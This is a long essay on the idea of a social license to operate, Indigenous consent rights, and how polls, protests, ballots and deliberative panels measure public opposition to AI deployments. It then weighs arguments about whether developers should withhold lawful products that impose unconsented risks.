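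The Kantian version supplies the moral premise that the license metaphor lacks, but it replaces the acceptance people actually give with the acceptance they could reasonably give. The town's welcome for the smelter then counts for little, since nobody could reasonably agree to secret lead poisoning, and the anger about the sensor counts for little too. Actual opinions remain important evidence, because residents know things about their own lives that planners do not, and because a company that judges alone what other people could reasonably accept will usually decide in favor of its own plans.

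Taebi (2017) makes a related argument about risky technologies in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*. Policymakers tend to concentrate on whether the public accepts a technology, and he argues that they can miss morally important features, particularly when risks cross borders or last for generations. His test case is a repository where several countries would bury their nuclear waste together. A survey in the host region might find a majority in favor, but it could not include the people who will live above the waste in three hundred years. A yes-or-no question also would not show whether it is fair for one country to store another country's nuclear waste. Ethical analyses, in turn, typically leave out stakeholders' opinions, so they lack information that a thorough evaluation needs.

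Taebi proposes joining the two kinds of study through wide reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Someone using it starts with considered judgments about particular cases, moral principles that might explain those judgments, and background theories about people and society. Where these conflict, the person revises whichever seems least secure until they all fit together. In the repository case, one judgment to examine would be residents' conviction that they should not have to take foreign waste. It might survive as a principle that whoever benefits from electricity should bear its burdens. It would probably not survive if residents held it only because they believed buried waste could explode like a bomb.

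The method shows how public opinion can inform a moral argument without deciding it. It is less helpful when a company has to choose, because it has no rule for how to weigh each judgment, and two careful people can reach different conclusions. It also doesn't specify who should do the reflecting. A panel that the company appoints may settle into an equilibrium that suits the company.

Another way to give acceptance more moral content is to set a stricter standard for it. According to Glückler and Gutiérrez, a 2025 article by Hugh Breakey, Graham Wood and Charles Sampford argues that social legitimacy requires people to respect, support or trust an operation, whereas toleration suffices at the lowest passing level of the Thomson and Boutilier pyramid. The stricter standard would exclude a town that has merely given up, but not one that trusts a company that is lying to it. *Practitioner Summary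 IV* addresses that problem by recommending an "authentic" social license, which a company builds on genuine engagement, integrity and ethical practice. This is good advice to a company, but as a definition it is open to Dare's second objection, because someone must judge whether the practice was ethical before calling the license authentic.

### Free, prior and informed consent

A refusal can settle a matter by itself when the person refusing has a right to decide it. A homeowner can tell a salesman to leave without showing that his visit would be harmful. Indigenous peoples have the best-developed claim to a collective right of this kind, known as free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody coerces or pressures the community, prior if the community gives it before the authorities approve a project, and informed if the community understands what the project involves and its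 likely effects.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007. It calls on governments to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through those peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Under its firmer provisions, governments may not move a people off its land, or allow hazardous materials to be stored there, without consent. The Declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends on national laws, the policies of lenders such as the World Bank, and the International Labour Organization's 1989 convention, which binds the countries that have ratified it. Governments often deny that the duty to seek consent gives communities a veto over every project.

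Even with these limits, an observer can identify the people who hold the right, their territory and the body that speaks for them, and can ask whether that body said yes. In Chile's Salar de Atacama, Indigenous and environmental rules require companies and the state to include the Atacameño communities in consultations. Glückler and Gutiérrez follow one lithium project there, Rockwood Lithium's plan to modify its evaporation ponds. After Chile's environmental agency rejected the plan, talks led to a 2016 agreement between the company and the Council of Atacameño Peoples. The project received final approval that year, more than seven years after the application. The twelve village councils that rejected Vedanta's bauxite mine in Odisha had a stronger position because the Supreme Court had given them a legal veto.

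The townspeople of Esquel, in Argentina, had no comparable right. The provincial government refused to let them see the environmental impact assessment for a planned mine, saying it was "too technical" for them. In a 2003 referendum, 81 percent voted against the project. The vote had no legal force, but it effectively stopped the mine, and the province later banned open-pit mining. Esquel's voters succeeded because the majority was overwhelming and politicians responded to it. A smaller or less organized town might have voted the same way without stopping the mine.

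No identifiable person holds the right to grant or refuse a social license. Anyone may claim to speak for the public that grants it, and a company that ignores a refusal does not thereby violate a particular person's right. Some writers want to close this gap between social license and consent. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) reviews the competing definitions and finds one that equates a social license with the right of Indigenous peoples and other affected groups to take part in decisions and give free, prior and informed consent throughout a project. This definition is appealing because a right of consent would protect poor or divided communities that have no power to stop a project.

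But extending the right to consent to everyone a project affects would make it unworkable. Two towns on the same river may want opposite things, and if both must consent, either can stop the other's project. Indigenous peoples' claim rests partly on their relation to the land and their right to self-determination, which a city's residents or a product's users do not automatically share. Merging the two ideas may also weaken the original right. Breakey worries that talk of social license can distract from more rigorous arrangements such as free, prior and informed consent, and a company might well prefer being judged on its popularity to asking a community for consent it can refuse.

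Members of a community that holds the right to consent may disagree about who represents them, and a council may agree to a bad bargain. The community's consent also does not make a project acceptable to people outside the territory who will bear some of the project's effects.

### What critics say about the concept

The critics in Canada's pipeline dispute objected that a social license has no issuer and no appeal, but the concept is vague in other ways too. Breakey lists questions that remain even if everyone agrees that it means acceptance. Must acceptance come only from people who live near a project, or also from distant people who care about its effects on animals or the climate? How many objectors are enough? What happens when families desperate for work support a project and people who fish for pleasure oppose it? Adani's Carmichael coal mine in Australia is such a case. QUT's *Community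 engagement and social licence to operate* notes that local groups benefiting from the jobs support it, while state and national groups oppose it on environmental grounds.

Breakey replies that people also disagree about fairness and integrity, and cites two researchers who observed that community members understand the idea of a social license easily enough without a technical definition. This only partly answers the objection. Calling a wage unfair offers a judgment that others can dispute, but announcing that a company has lost its license seems to report a ruling that nobody has made. Opponents can avoid this problem by saying who objects and why, without mentioning a license.

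Another complaint is that public sentiment is a poor guide. Stuart and colleagues describe how people form their judgments from personal experience, gossip, press reports and technical studies. Some of this information is wrong, and people interpret it through their existing beliefs, so the same study can lead them to opposite conclusions. Breakey adds that communities can be selfish, that a noisy minority or a well-connected elite can steer them, and that campaign groups have their own need for money and visibility. A company that has hired staff and invested under existing law can fairly complain if its plans are undone when public opinion shifts. The burden also falls unevenly, because new industries face more suspicion than familiar ones and large companies can afford community relations departments that small competitors cannot. QUT describes a contagion effect in greyhound racing, where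 the whole industry lost its social license because particular operators mistreated animals.

The usual reply is that official channels have similar faults. Companies can capture regulators and politicians, and a well-funded company can use the courts more easily than scattered residents can. Breakey argues that when people have tried the established methods and failed, public anger may finally make an elected government examine an industry's standards and conduct. This is a strong reason to reopen a decision but a weaker reason to let the angriest people make it, since they may be too badly informed to judge any better than a compromised regulator.

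Critics on the left have nearly the opposite worry, that the concept serves companies too well. Owen and Kemp trace its rise to the mining industry's unpopularity, and argued in 2013 that treating community relations as risk management limited the industry's ability to adopt more participatory ways of working. Parsons, Lacey and Moffat (2014), in *Maintaining legitimacy of a contested practice*, studied how the minerals industry understands the term. They thought it could shift power toward communities, but found that pressures to justify mining, limit regulation, marginalize dissent and confine the issue to the local level limited this shift. *Constructing the Meaning of Social Licence* (2014), an analysis of mining companies' sustainability reports and an industry conference, found that the language obscured who was acting and favored existing power relations. Murrey and Jackson (2023)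 go further, criticizing the concept's racialized and colonial logic in the extractive industries.

The mining industry made the term popular, and companies can easily exploit it. A company can hold one town hall meeting, mention a certificate and announce that it has a social license. Breakey points out that companies can abuse any moral term this way, and that this one also helps executives raise ethical concerns their boards might otherwise neglect. However, Glückler and Gutiérrez cite a consulting firm's finding that, despite the concept's wide use, there is little evidence that it has changed project planning to include communities' views. Still, when a company claims acceptance, a journalist can check the claim by asking the neighbors.

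Such a check has to go beyond looking for protesters. Glückler and Gutiérrez describe communities that stayed quiet without endorsing a project. Fear can keep people quiet. Without consulting the affected communities, Venezuela's government signed a contract allowing Chevron to expand oil production. The communities did not demand a say, and the government has a record of using police force against dissent. People may also lack the information they would need to object. The Sydvaranger iron mine in northern Norway reopened in 2009 without local resistance, partly because residents remembered the old mine. The company soon sought to double production and began using unapproved chemicals. Residents later said they had not realized that reopening would mean more mine waste in the fjord.

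The third situation is dependence on a single employer. Earlier research on pulp and paper mills in four countries found that several mills with poor environmental records faced no local opposition because they stood in towns that relied on them for work. Glückler and Gutiérrez admit that such towns are hard to classify, since residents usually get the jobs and income they expect. It is fairer to ask what residents knew and what they stood to lose by objecting than to treat every contented town as intimidated or deceived, as critics can do.

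### Opposition as evidence and as a moral reason

If "social license" means only acceptance, having or lacking one does not settle whether a project is justified, though public opposition still bears on the decision.

Opposition is evidence about the project. Residents may notice that their wells are falling before the company's engineers do, and the Canadian Wheat Board's fears about its export customers were better evidence about the market than a safety review could provide. The strength of the evidence depends on what the objectors know and how they came to believe it. If their case rests on a rumor that proves false, it loses most of its value as evidence.

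People who are mistaken still have an interest in having a say over what others do to their surroundings, so their objection keeps some moral weight. The way a company proceeds can also change how much a project hurts people. Vanclay observes that a project's perceived legitimacy affects how people experience its social impacts, so a road that residents think someone forced on them may be harder to live beside than the same road built with their agreement. But a mistaken objection to a harmless sensor is a reason to explain, listen and perhaps wait, while an informed objection to a serious and unavoidable risk may be a reason to stop.

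How strong a reason public opposition gives a company to abandon a lawful project depends on how heavy a burden the project imposes, whether people can avoid it, whether they have had a fair hearing, and what others would lose without the project. Where a community has a right of consent, its refusal is normally decisive. In other cases, anyone who says that a company must give up a lawful project because the public opposes it still has to show why the opposition outweighs what would be lost.

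## Who the public is and what counts as opposition

A mining company can start to find out whether people accept its mine by asking in the nearest village, but an AI developer usually has no such local community to ask. Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applications. The employers are its users and may be delighted with it. The applicants bear most of its effects, though they never chose it and may not know it exists. Many other people have read about such tools and dislike the idea, although no tool will ever rank them.

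The affected public is everyone who bears a deployment's effects, whether or not they use it. Here that is mainly the applicants, but also the employers. The general public is the whole population that a national poll samples, including retired people who will never apply for another job. The applicants may oppose the tool while the employers do not and the country as a whole is divided.

Developers know their users best, because users pay, leave ratings and generate data. People who avoid a product, or who are harmed by someone else's use of it, provide none of this information. Campaign groups have the opposite bias, since they mostly hear from people with complaints.

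A national poll represents the affected public reasonably well when a product reaches nearly everyone, as the biggest chatbots now do through schools, offices and search engines. It works poorly for a product that affects only a small group, such as a camera that detects falls in care homes, because a sample of a thousand adults would include few care home residents, if any, and could not show what they think of it.

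### What national polls find

Most of the evidence concerns the general public and AI as a whole. The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and found that 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned and 18 percent were more excited, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

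Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The total has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, and with a margin of error of 1.8 points the latest movement could be due to chance. But between 2024 and 2026 the mainly concerned share rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

People can be concerned about a technology without opposing its use. Parents may be more concerned than excited when a teenager learns to drive and still lend them the car. Saying that AI is moving too fast comes closer to demanding action. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9 to 11, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow. But someone who wants AI to slow down has not said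 which company should give up which product.

Disliking AI companies does not amount to wanting their products gone, just as people who can't stand their water company still want water. In autumn 2026, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five were not fans of the AI giants. In June 2026, YouGov (2026) had found that 77 percent of Britons viewed tobacco companies unfavorably.

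Opinion differs in much of the rest of the world. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* draws on a 2025 online survey of more than 30,000 people in 33 markets. Respondents rated how well 21 types of company fulfill their responsibilities to society compared with other types. AI companies ranked relatively high in China and Kenya and much lower in Britain and the United States, where technology companies still ranked near the top.

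Ipsos' 2026 AI Monitor, a survey of 32 countries, shows a similar divide. *The British reserve*, also from Ipsos, reports that products using AI make 62 percent of Britons nervous, against an average of 50 percent. In Malaysia, 70 percent said such products had more benefits than drawbacks (Malay Mail, 2026). Online surveys tend to miss poor and rural people in countries where many lack internet access, so they may somewhat overstate enthusiasm there. Enthusiasm is also not universal outside the West. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. In Pew's American survey that June, 50 percent were mainly concerned.

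This matters for any developer that sells worldwide. American polls may give it a reason to hold back a product in the United States, but they are weak evidence of what Malaysians think. A developer that withdraws the product everywhere because of those polls is treating the American public as the whole public, and Malaysians might lose something they want.

### Wording and weak opinions

The pace question shows how much a poll result can depend on the answers offered. YouGov's three results from early May add up to 100 percent, so it apparently gave no figure for people who were unsure. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question from May 29 to June 1, 12 percent gave none of the three answers. Pew had offered "not sure" as an answer in February, when it surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

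| Survey of US adults, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not reported | 71% |
| YouGov, late May to June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

Opinion seems to have changed little, although the headline figures, taken in order, suggest that alarm rose sharply in spring and then fell back. Among people with a view, between 71 and 75 percent thought AI was moving too fast, however the pollster asked (last column). The majority is real, but a sizable minority of Americans had no opinion unless the poll required one.

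Agreement with a statement is even easier to obtain. In the same poll that found 65 percent worried about the pace, 65 percent also agreed that AI will open up ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine, a remark by Google's chief executive that YouGov left unattributed. In addition, 54 percent agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will change jobs much as earlier technologies did. An industry lobbyist and a campaigner could therefore each cite a majority from that poll. People taking surveys tend to agree with whatever sounds reasonable, but only 22 percent accepted AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence.

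The sponsor's choice of question matters too. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and reported that people were excited about many uses of AI and preferred fostering its advance to protecting the industries it affects. But someone can sincerely prefer progress when the alternative is protecting industries and still think AI is moving too fast.

People can also hold a real opinion on an issue that matters little to them. In a June 2026 survey by Britain's statistics office, adults most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues facing the country, each at between 70 and 88 percent (ONS, 2026). GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The two findings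 are compatible because many people seem to expect AI to become a serious problem but to give it little thought now.

### Opinions about particular uses

General unease about AI is a poor guide to what people think of a particular deployment. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a British survey from November 2024, focused on specific uses for this reason. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), based on a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, found that 52 percent thought AI had more risks than benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. But when King's College London asked about AI in clinical decisions in the National Health Service, 38 percent were opposed and 37 percent in favor.

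Strong views were less evenly balanced, with 15 percent strongly opposed to clinical AI and 8 percent strongly in favor. Respondents also overestimated its current use, guessing on average that 39 percent of family doctors already used AI for clinical decisions when the true figure was 8 percent. Some may have been objecting to a change they thought had mostly happened.

Americans draw similar distinctions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number thought AI did more harm than good in daily life and education, but that people were divided about health care. Opinion can also depend on how a single industry uses AI. Gallup found that consumers seemed willing to accept AI as a creative tool in advertising but were less comfortable when it replaced people's images and voices.

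A more specific question does not always get a milder response. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, Americans were more negative about data centers in their own communities than in the country as a whole. Sixty percent opposed them locally and 24 percent were in favor, while 48 percent thought building new ones nationally was bad and 22 percent thought it was good.

Another source of confusion is that people can decline a product without wanting to deny it to others. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, tested this in April 2026 with 200 American adults recruited through a paid survey site. They described four services, two in the home and two in a hospital, including one that alerts you when an elderly parent falls and one that monitors a patient's emotional state and alerts the care team to distress. Each service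 came in three versions, as a chatbot, as a robot acting on its own and as a robot that a person controls remotely. For each of the twelve versions, participants rated whether they would seek it out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it.

Participants supported the services for other people far more than they wanted them for themselves. This gap partly reflects need, since someone whose parents are healthy has no use for a fall alarm. The researchers told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, so the answers show what people think of a product that works. Two hundred paid volunteers cannot represent the country. Still, the result is a reason not to count everyone who would not use a product as someone who opposes its deployment.

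### Use, protest, ballots and panels

Developers often cite use as better evidence of public opinion than polls, but many people who distrust AI use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots and 24 percent used them daily. In another February survey, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent had used AI and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. Since those figures add up to 121 percent, at least 21 percent of Americans had used AI without trusting it much. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found the same mixture in Britain, where half the population used AI every week.

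People who use a product find it worth having in the world as it is, but they may still wish the world were different. An applicant may write a cover letter with a chatbot because all the other applicants do, while wishing that nobody could. In the June survey from King's College London, 70 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Counting users also leaves out people affected by a product they don't use, such as an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator.

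People tend to expect better for themselves than for everyone else. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected it to help, while 31 percent expected it to harm them personally and 23 percent expected it to help them. The gap could mean that people like what AI does for them and fear what it does to others, but it may have little to do with AI, since YouGov has found on many topics that Americans are more cheerful about their own lives than about other people's.

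Protest shows how strongly participants feel, since striking or joining a blockade takes some sacrifice, but it does not show how many people agree with them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A few thousand voice actors may therefore be more vocal than millions of listeners who would enjoy cheaper audiobooks. Companies can organize too, usually with more money. An organized minority may be self-interested, but it may also be the only group that has noticed a harm. A developer can find out which by checking the group's claims.

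A ballot puts one definite question to everyone entitled to vote, and the result can be binding. But the voters may not be the people affected. A town can approve a plant whose smoke drifts over the next town, or reject one that would have served the whole region. People who care about the issue are more likely to vote, which may be a merit. Most AI products never face a ballot because they aren't tied to a place, but data centers need sites, and many American towns voted on them in November 2026.

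Deliberative panels are meant to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue. Organizers choose participants at random, often about a hundred, and adjust the group to resemble the population. Over several days, participants read briefings, question experts from opposing sides, discuss the issue in small groups and then give their views. In some designs, they also answer the same questions at the start. If most of them still object to a product at the end, their opposition is unlikely to come from ignorance of the issue.

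Panel members who have been briefed by experts no longer resemble the public, who have not. A random panel of 100 also has a margin of error of about ten points, and whoever picks the experts can tilt the result. Campaigners who want strong public agreement before anyone builds superintelligence would have to decide whether a poll, a ballot or a panel could show that agreement.

### Counting heads and adding stakes

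Suppose a company offers an AI route planner in a town of 100 people. It saves ten delivery drivers a lot of time by sending their vans down quiet streets, where 60 residents lose some sleep. The other 30 people live on other streets and notice nothing. Each driver gains 10 units of well-being, each resident on the quiet streets loses 1, and people support or oppose the planner according to how it affects them.

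A head count favors stopping the deployment by 60 to 10, but the total of gains and losses favors going ahead, since the drivers gain 100 units and the residents lose 60. If the vans came earlier in the morning and each resident lost 2 units, the head count would stay the same, but the residents would lose 120 units in total, so both methods would favor stopping.

| Loss per resident | Head count | Total gain | Total loss | Net |
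|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60 to 10 against | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| 2 units | 60 to 10 against | 100 | 120 | −20 |

Accurate surveys would also give different results depending on which group was surveyed. A survey of users would find all ten in favor. A survey of the 70 people the planner affects would find 86 percent opposed, and a poll of the whole town would find 60 percent opposed and 30 percent with no view.

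The result reverses once each resident loses more than about 1.7 units, and nobody can measure lost sleep that finely. The company will probably make the estimate, and it would benefit from finding that residents lose 1 unit rather than 2. A head count avoids this measurement problem, but only by counting a ruined night the same as a brief annoyance.

Neither method accounts for how the losses are spread. If one resident lost 60 units and the other 59 lost nothing, the total would be unchanged and the head count would become 10 to 1 in favor. Yet most people would think it worse to ruin one person's life than to disturb 60 people slightly. It also matters whether the residents are already worse off than the drivers.

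Both counts also leave out compensation. In the milder case, the drivers could pay every resident enough to make up for the loss and still keep 40 units between them. The residents would have little left to complain about if the drivers actually paid, but the mere ability to pay doesn't help someone lying awake. With the earlier vans, the drivers could not cover the loss even by giving up everything they gained.

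Some objections are not about the size of a loss. If the planner tracked residents' phones without permission, the tracking would wrong them even if they slept soundly. Residents may also object that nobody asked them. Both counts also depend on people knowing what is happening to them, and half the residents might never connect the vans with the software. A poll would then find only 30 against 10, although the same 60 people were losing sleep.

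### What makes opposition weightier

The breadth of opposition is its easiest feature to measure. Opposition that spans parties, ages and regions is unlikely to come from a single campaign. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of independents and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Few political opinions in the United States are so evenly shared. But agreement about the speed of AI gives a developer only a weak reason to withdraw a particular product.

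The intensity of opposition is harder to judge from a poll, because people can tick "strongly oppose" without giving anything up. What they are willing to give up is better evidence. In the UK, 42 percent of adults told King's College London that they deliberately limit how much AI they use. They have at least changed their behavior, although their most common reason was privacy and security, which a developer might be able to fix. Strikers who lose wages show more intensity than people who leave a critical comment.

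Whether opposition persists helps to distinguish a settled objection from a reaction to something new. The share of Americans mainly concerned about AI has held steady in Pew's surveys since 2023. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University and asking different questions, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Because the two series disagree, it would be unwise to rely on only one, and neither measures whether people have got used to a specific product. To find that out, a developer would have to survey the same people before launch and again after a year of living with the product.

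Opposition also deserves more weight when the objectors understand what they are objecting to. They need to be roughly right about the facts their objection rests on, such as whether the company keeps a recording of their voice, but they can dislike their recorded voice being used to sell insurance without knowing how the model works. If better information would make the objection disappear, the developer should supply it and ask again, then give more weight to any objection that remains.

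Direct exposure matters because exposed people bear the burden and often know most about it. King's College London (2026) analyzed workers and parents separately in an April survey and found parents much more likely to be worried than excited. Exposure can also make an objection stronger than one shared by many more people. Suppose a hundred illustrators have lost their livelihoods to an image generator trained on their work, while millions of people merely find AI art distasteful. The illustrators have the stronger objection, but a national sample of a thousand would almost certainly include none of them, so a developer who wants to hear it has to seek them out.

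## The argument that developers should hold back

The illustrators who lost their work to an image generator have a serious complaint, but it takes further argument to show that the company should withdraw the product. The argument below combines parts supplied by philosophers of risk, legal scholars and AI campaigners.

1. Some AI deployments impose risks or lasting changes on people who have not agreed to them and cannot avoid them.
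2. The legality of a deployment does not answer these people's complaint, because the law may be out of date, silent, or written to suit the industry.
3. A private company has no standing to settle the matter for them.
4. So broad, informed opposition gives a developer a strong reason, and perhaps a duty, to forgo the deployment.

Snyder Caron and Gupta offered an early version of the argument in *The Social Contract for AI* (2020). They held that a social contract for a technology exists only once society has reached enough consensus to adopt it. They warned that recklessly pushing unsafe or unethical AI could set off a backlash that takes decades to resolve, and that imposing AI by stealth could cause social and political instability. This is largely a warning to the industry, much like Cooney's to mining companies. The four-step argument, by contrast, is moral, so if it works, it also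 applies to a company that expects no backlash.

### Risks people have not agreed to bear

Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to bear. A company that tests driverless taxis imposes a risk on pedestrians, and one that sells software for screening job applications imposes a risk of unfair rejection on applicants.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. For most of the 24 AI risks considered, the 272 experts gave primary responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI but judged other groups the most vulnerable. They put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent for every risk, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Those percentages deserve little trust. Forecasting tournaments that counted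 only much larger disasters produced estimates below half a percent. But the finding that some people control the risks while others are exposed to them doesn't depend on those estimates.

One objection is that everyone imposes risks on strangers all the time. As Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, if every imposed risk needed actual consent, you could veto my driving in your town and I could veto your coal fire. If the argument for holding back relies on a right never to bear a risk without agreeing to it, it forbids nearly everything.

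Hansson's answer starts from a weaker right. People have a right not to have others expose them to risk, but other considerations can override it. He then tries five rules for when they do, each fixing a fault in the one before.

| Others may expose a person to a risk only if... | What happens under this rule |
|---|---|
| someone gains more than the risk costs | One person can suffer so that another profits |
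| she herself gains more than the risk costs her | All traffic stops, because strangers' driving does nothing for her |
| she herself gains more, or many people run the same risk under a system that benefits her overall | People can drive, but they cannot trade one kind of risk for another |
| the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class can do nearly all the dangerous work for a slight gain |
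| that system is also equitable | Hansson proposes this rule, provisionally |

The last rule allows driving, since nearly everyone gains from a society with cars. Under the first rule, the maker of the screening software could point to the money that employers save. The last rule instead requires the company to show the applicant that she is better off in a society that lets employers use such software, and that she gets a fair share of the gains. An illustrator may well benefit from AI in medicine and still get much less than a fair share of the gains.

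McCarthy (1997) reaches a similar position in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* but keeps the language of rights. He argues that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, but that rights aren't absolute. If you are away and I need a little of your medicine to stay alive, I may take it, though I owe you compensation. Likewise, a person may impose a risk if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person exposed.

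McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A 10 percent chance of a 10-unit harm, a 1 percent chance of a 100-unit harm and a certain one-unit harm all count the same. Very little good is therefore enough to justify an ordinary drive. Speeding requires something like an emergency, and in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing someone to severe radiation.

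This measure covers one exposed person at a time, which is a problem for products with enormous reach. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each person's burden is tiny, about the same as the risk McCarthy imagines he imposes on a man who lives by the road when he takes a Sunday drive in the country. Yet about 100 people will die. A developer who cites only the individual risk or only the total leaves out either the deaths or how thinly the risk is spread.

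Some of the changes that AI brings injure nobody, so the argument also needs to explain why imposing them can be wrong. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers an explanation in *Imposing Risk* (2017), which Kenneth Simons reviewed for Jotwell. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap, which takes away the option of walking there safely even if nobody steps in it. Simons objects that a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it might kill him at any time whatever he does, has wronged him without making any of his choices more dangerous. That is a good reason to doubt that lost options explain everything wrong with imposing risk, but they do explain the complaint against cameras that identify passersby. The cameras take away the option of visiting a clinic unrecognized, even from people whom no operator ever looks up.

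Oberdiek holds that a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that justifies it, given how that principle would benefit and burden them. This seems to let an Amish farmer veto cars, since he does not use them. Oberdiek replies that the farmer gains from a general principle allowing activities with similar risks and benefits. An AI developer can fairly say the same about ordinary software to people who never use it. The reply is much weaker for a system that might do enormous and permanent damage, because few other activities carry a similar risk, so the farmer gains little from a general principle that allows it.

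Oberdiek also requires people who impose a risk to describe it in its gravest form. For a West Virginia coal mine, that is the risk to the miners, not the average risk to everyone in coal country. A chatbot company would then have to report the danger to a suicidal teenager separately from the danger to a typical user. Simons asks whether the mine's operator must also describe the risk to inattentive miners, a question Oberdiek doesn't settle.

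Driving also differs from much of AI in having decades of accident figures. Hansson observes that for a layperson the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* proposes that philosophers judge risks by what is normal as well as what is probable. Nobody has had time to learn what is normal for a new kind of AI system. The comparison with driving therefore defeats a blanket demand for consent, but it does not excuse a developer who exposes people to a poorly understood risk without a fair benefit in return.

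### What a silent law settles

A company accused of imposing a risk will usually reply that it has broken no law. Legislatures exist to decide which risks people may impose on one another, and they can decide by doing nothing. If a parliament debates a bill to restrict screening software and votes it down, it has settled the matter for now. A company that gave way to the losing side would help that side get around the vote.

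Delay in lawmaking may not be a fault either. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". On his view, the people have an impulse and then the government responds, so a law that follows a product's release is not late.

Supporters of restraint reply that legislatures are silent for different reasons. One may have considered a practice and left it alone, another may never have heard of it, and a third may have dropped a bill because the industry lobbied against it. Silence looks much like a decision only in the first case. Ball also assumes a period when the public has reacted and the government hasn't yet. What a company does during that period affects what the government can still decide. A later law can make a company switch off a chatbot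 it runs on its own servers, but it can't call back copies of a model the company has published for anyone to download.

Harms can also go unregulated because nobody can identify the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. A study of the whole group would reveal the increase, but of the 15 or so people who fall ill, about 10 would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can tell which. Screening software could cause the same kind of harm. If employers would have rejected 900 of 1,000 older applicants without the software and reject 920 with it, the software has caused 20 rejections, but no applicant can know that hers was one of them. Few people demand a law against a harm they don't know they have suffered, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that the public has accepted the harm.

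The claim that industry shaped the law needs more care, because people who lose a vote often blame lobbyists. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that governments have left too much of AI governance to companies, partly because the companies presented themselves as the only ones who knew enough to do it. This is plausible in general, but an opponent still has to show that it happened with the rule in dispute.

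Even where there is a law, it matters how it came about. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes thin legality from thick. Thin legality is the outward form of law, such as published, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Thick legality requires that the political community made the rules itself, and that people can understand the reasons for the rules and challenge them. Abiri cites a study in China in which legal form alone made people see policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. A company could therefore win public confidence by publishing a rulebook and following it, even if no one outside the company had a say in the rules.

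All this supports the claim that legality alone doesn't settle whether a developer should deploy a product, but the strength of that claim varies a great deal. It is strong when the product is new and no legislature has considered it. It is weaker after open hearings and a fair vote, when the people exposed to the product can still object that the majority has treated them unjustly, but not that nobody with authority decided.

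### Whether a company may decide for everyone

If the law hasn't settled whether an AI system should be deployed, the company decides by launching it or not. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that AI systems already govern people, because they rank speech, filter job applicants and recommend or withhold things. He distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals safely, from legitimacy, which concerns by what right someone sets those goals and whether the people living under them accept that right.

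Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms let far more people publish, yet the public came to doubt that a handful of firms should control what everyone sees. Some firms responded by imitating public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions like a court. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company makes its decisions but not its right to make them.

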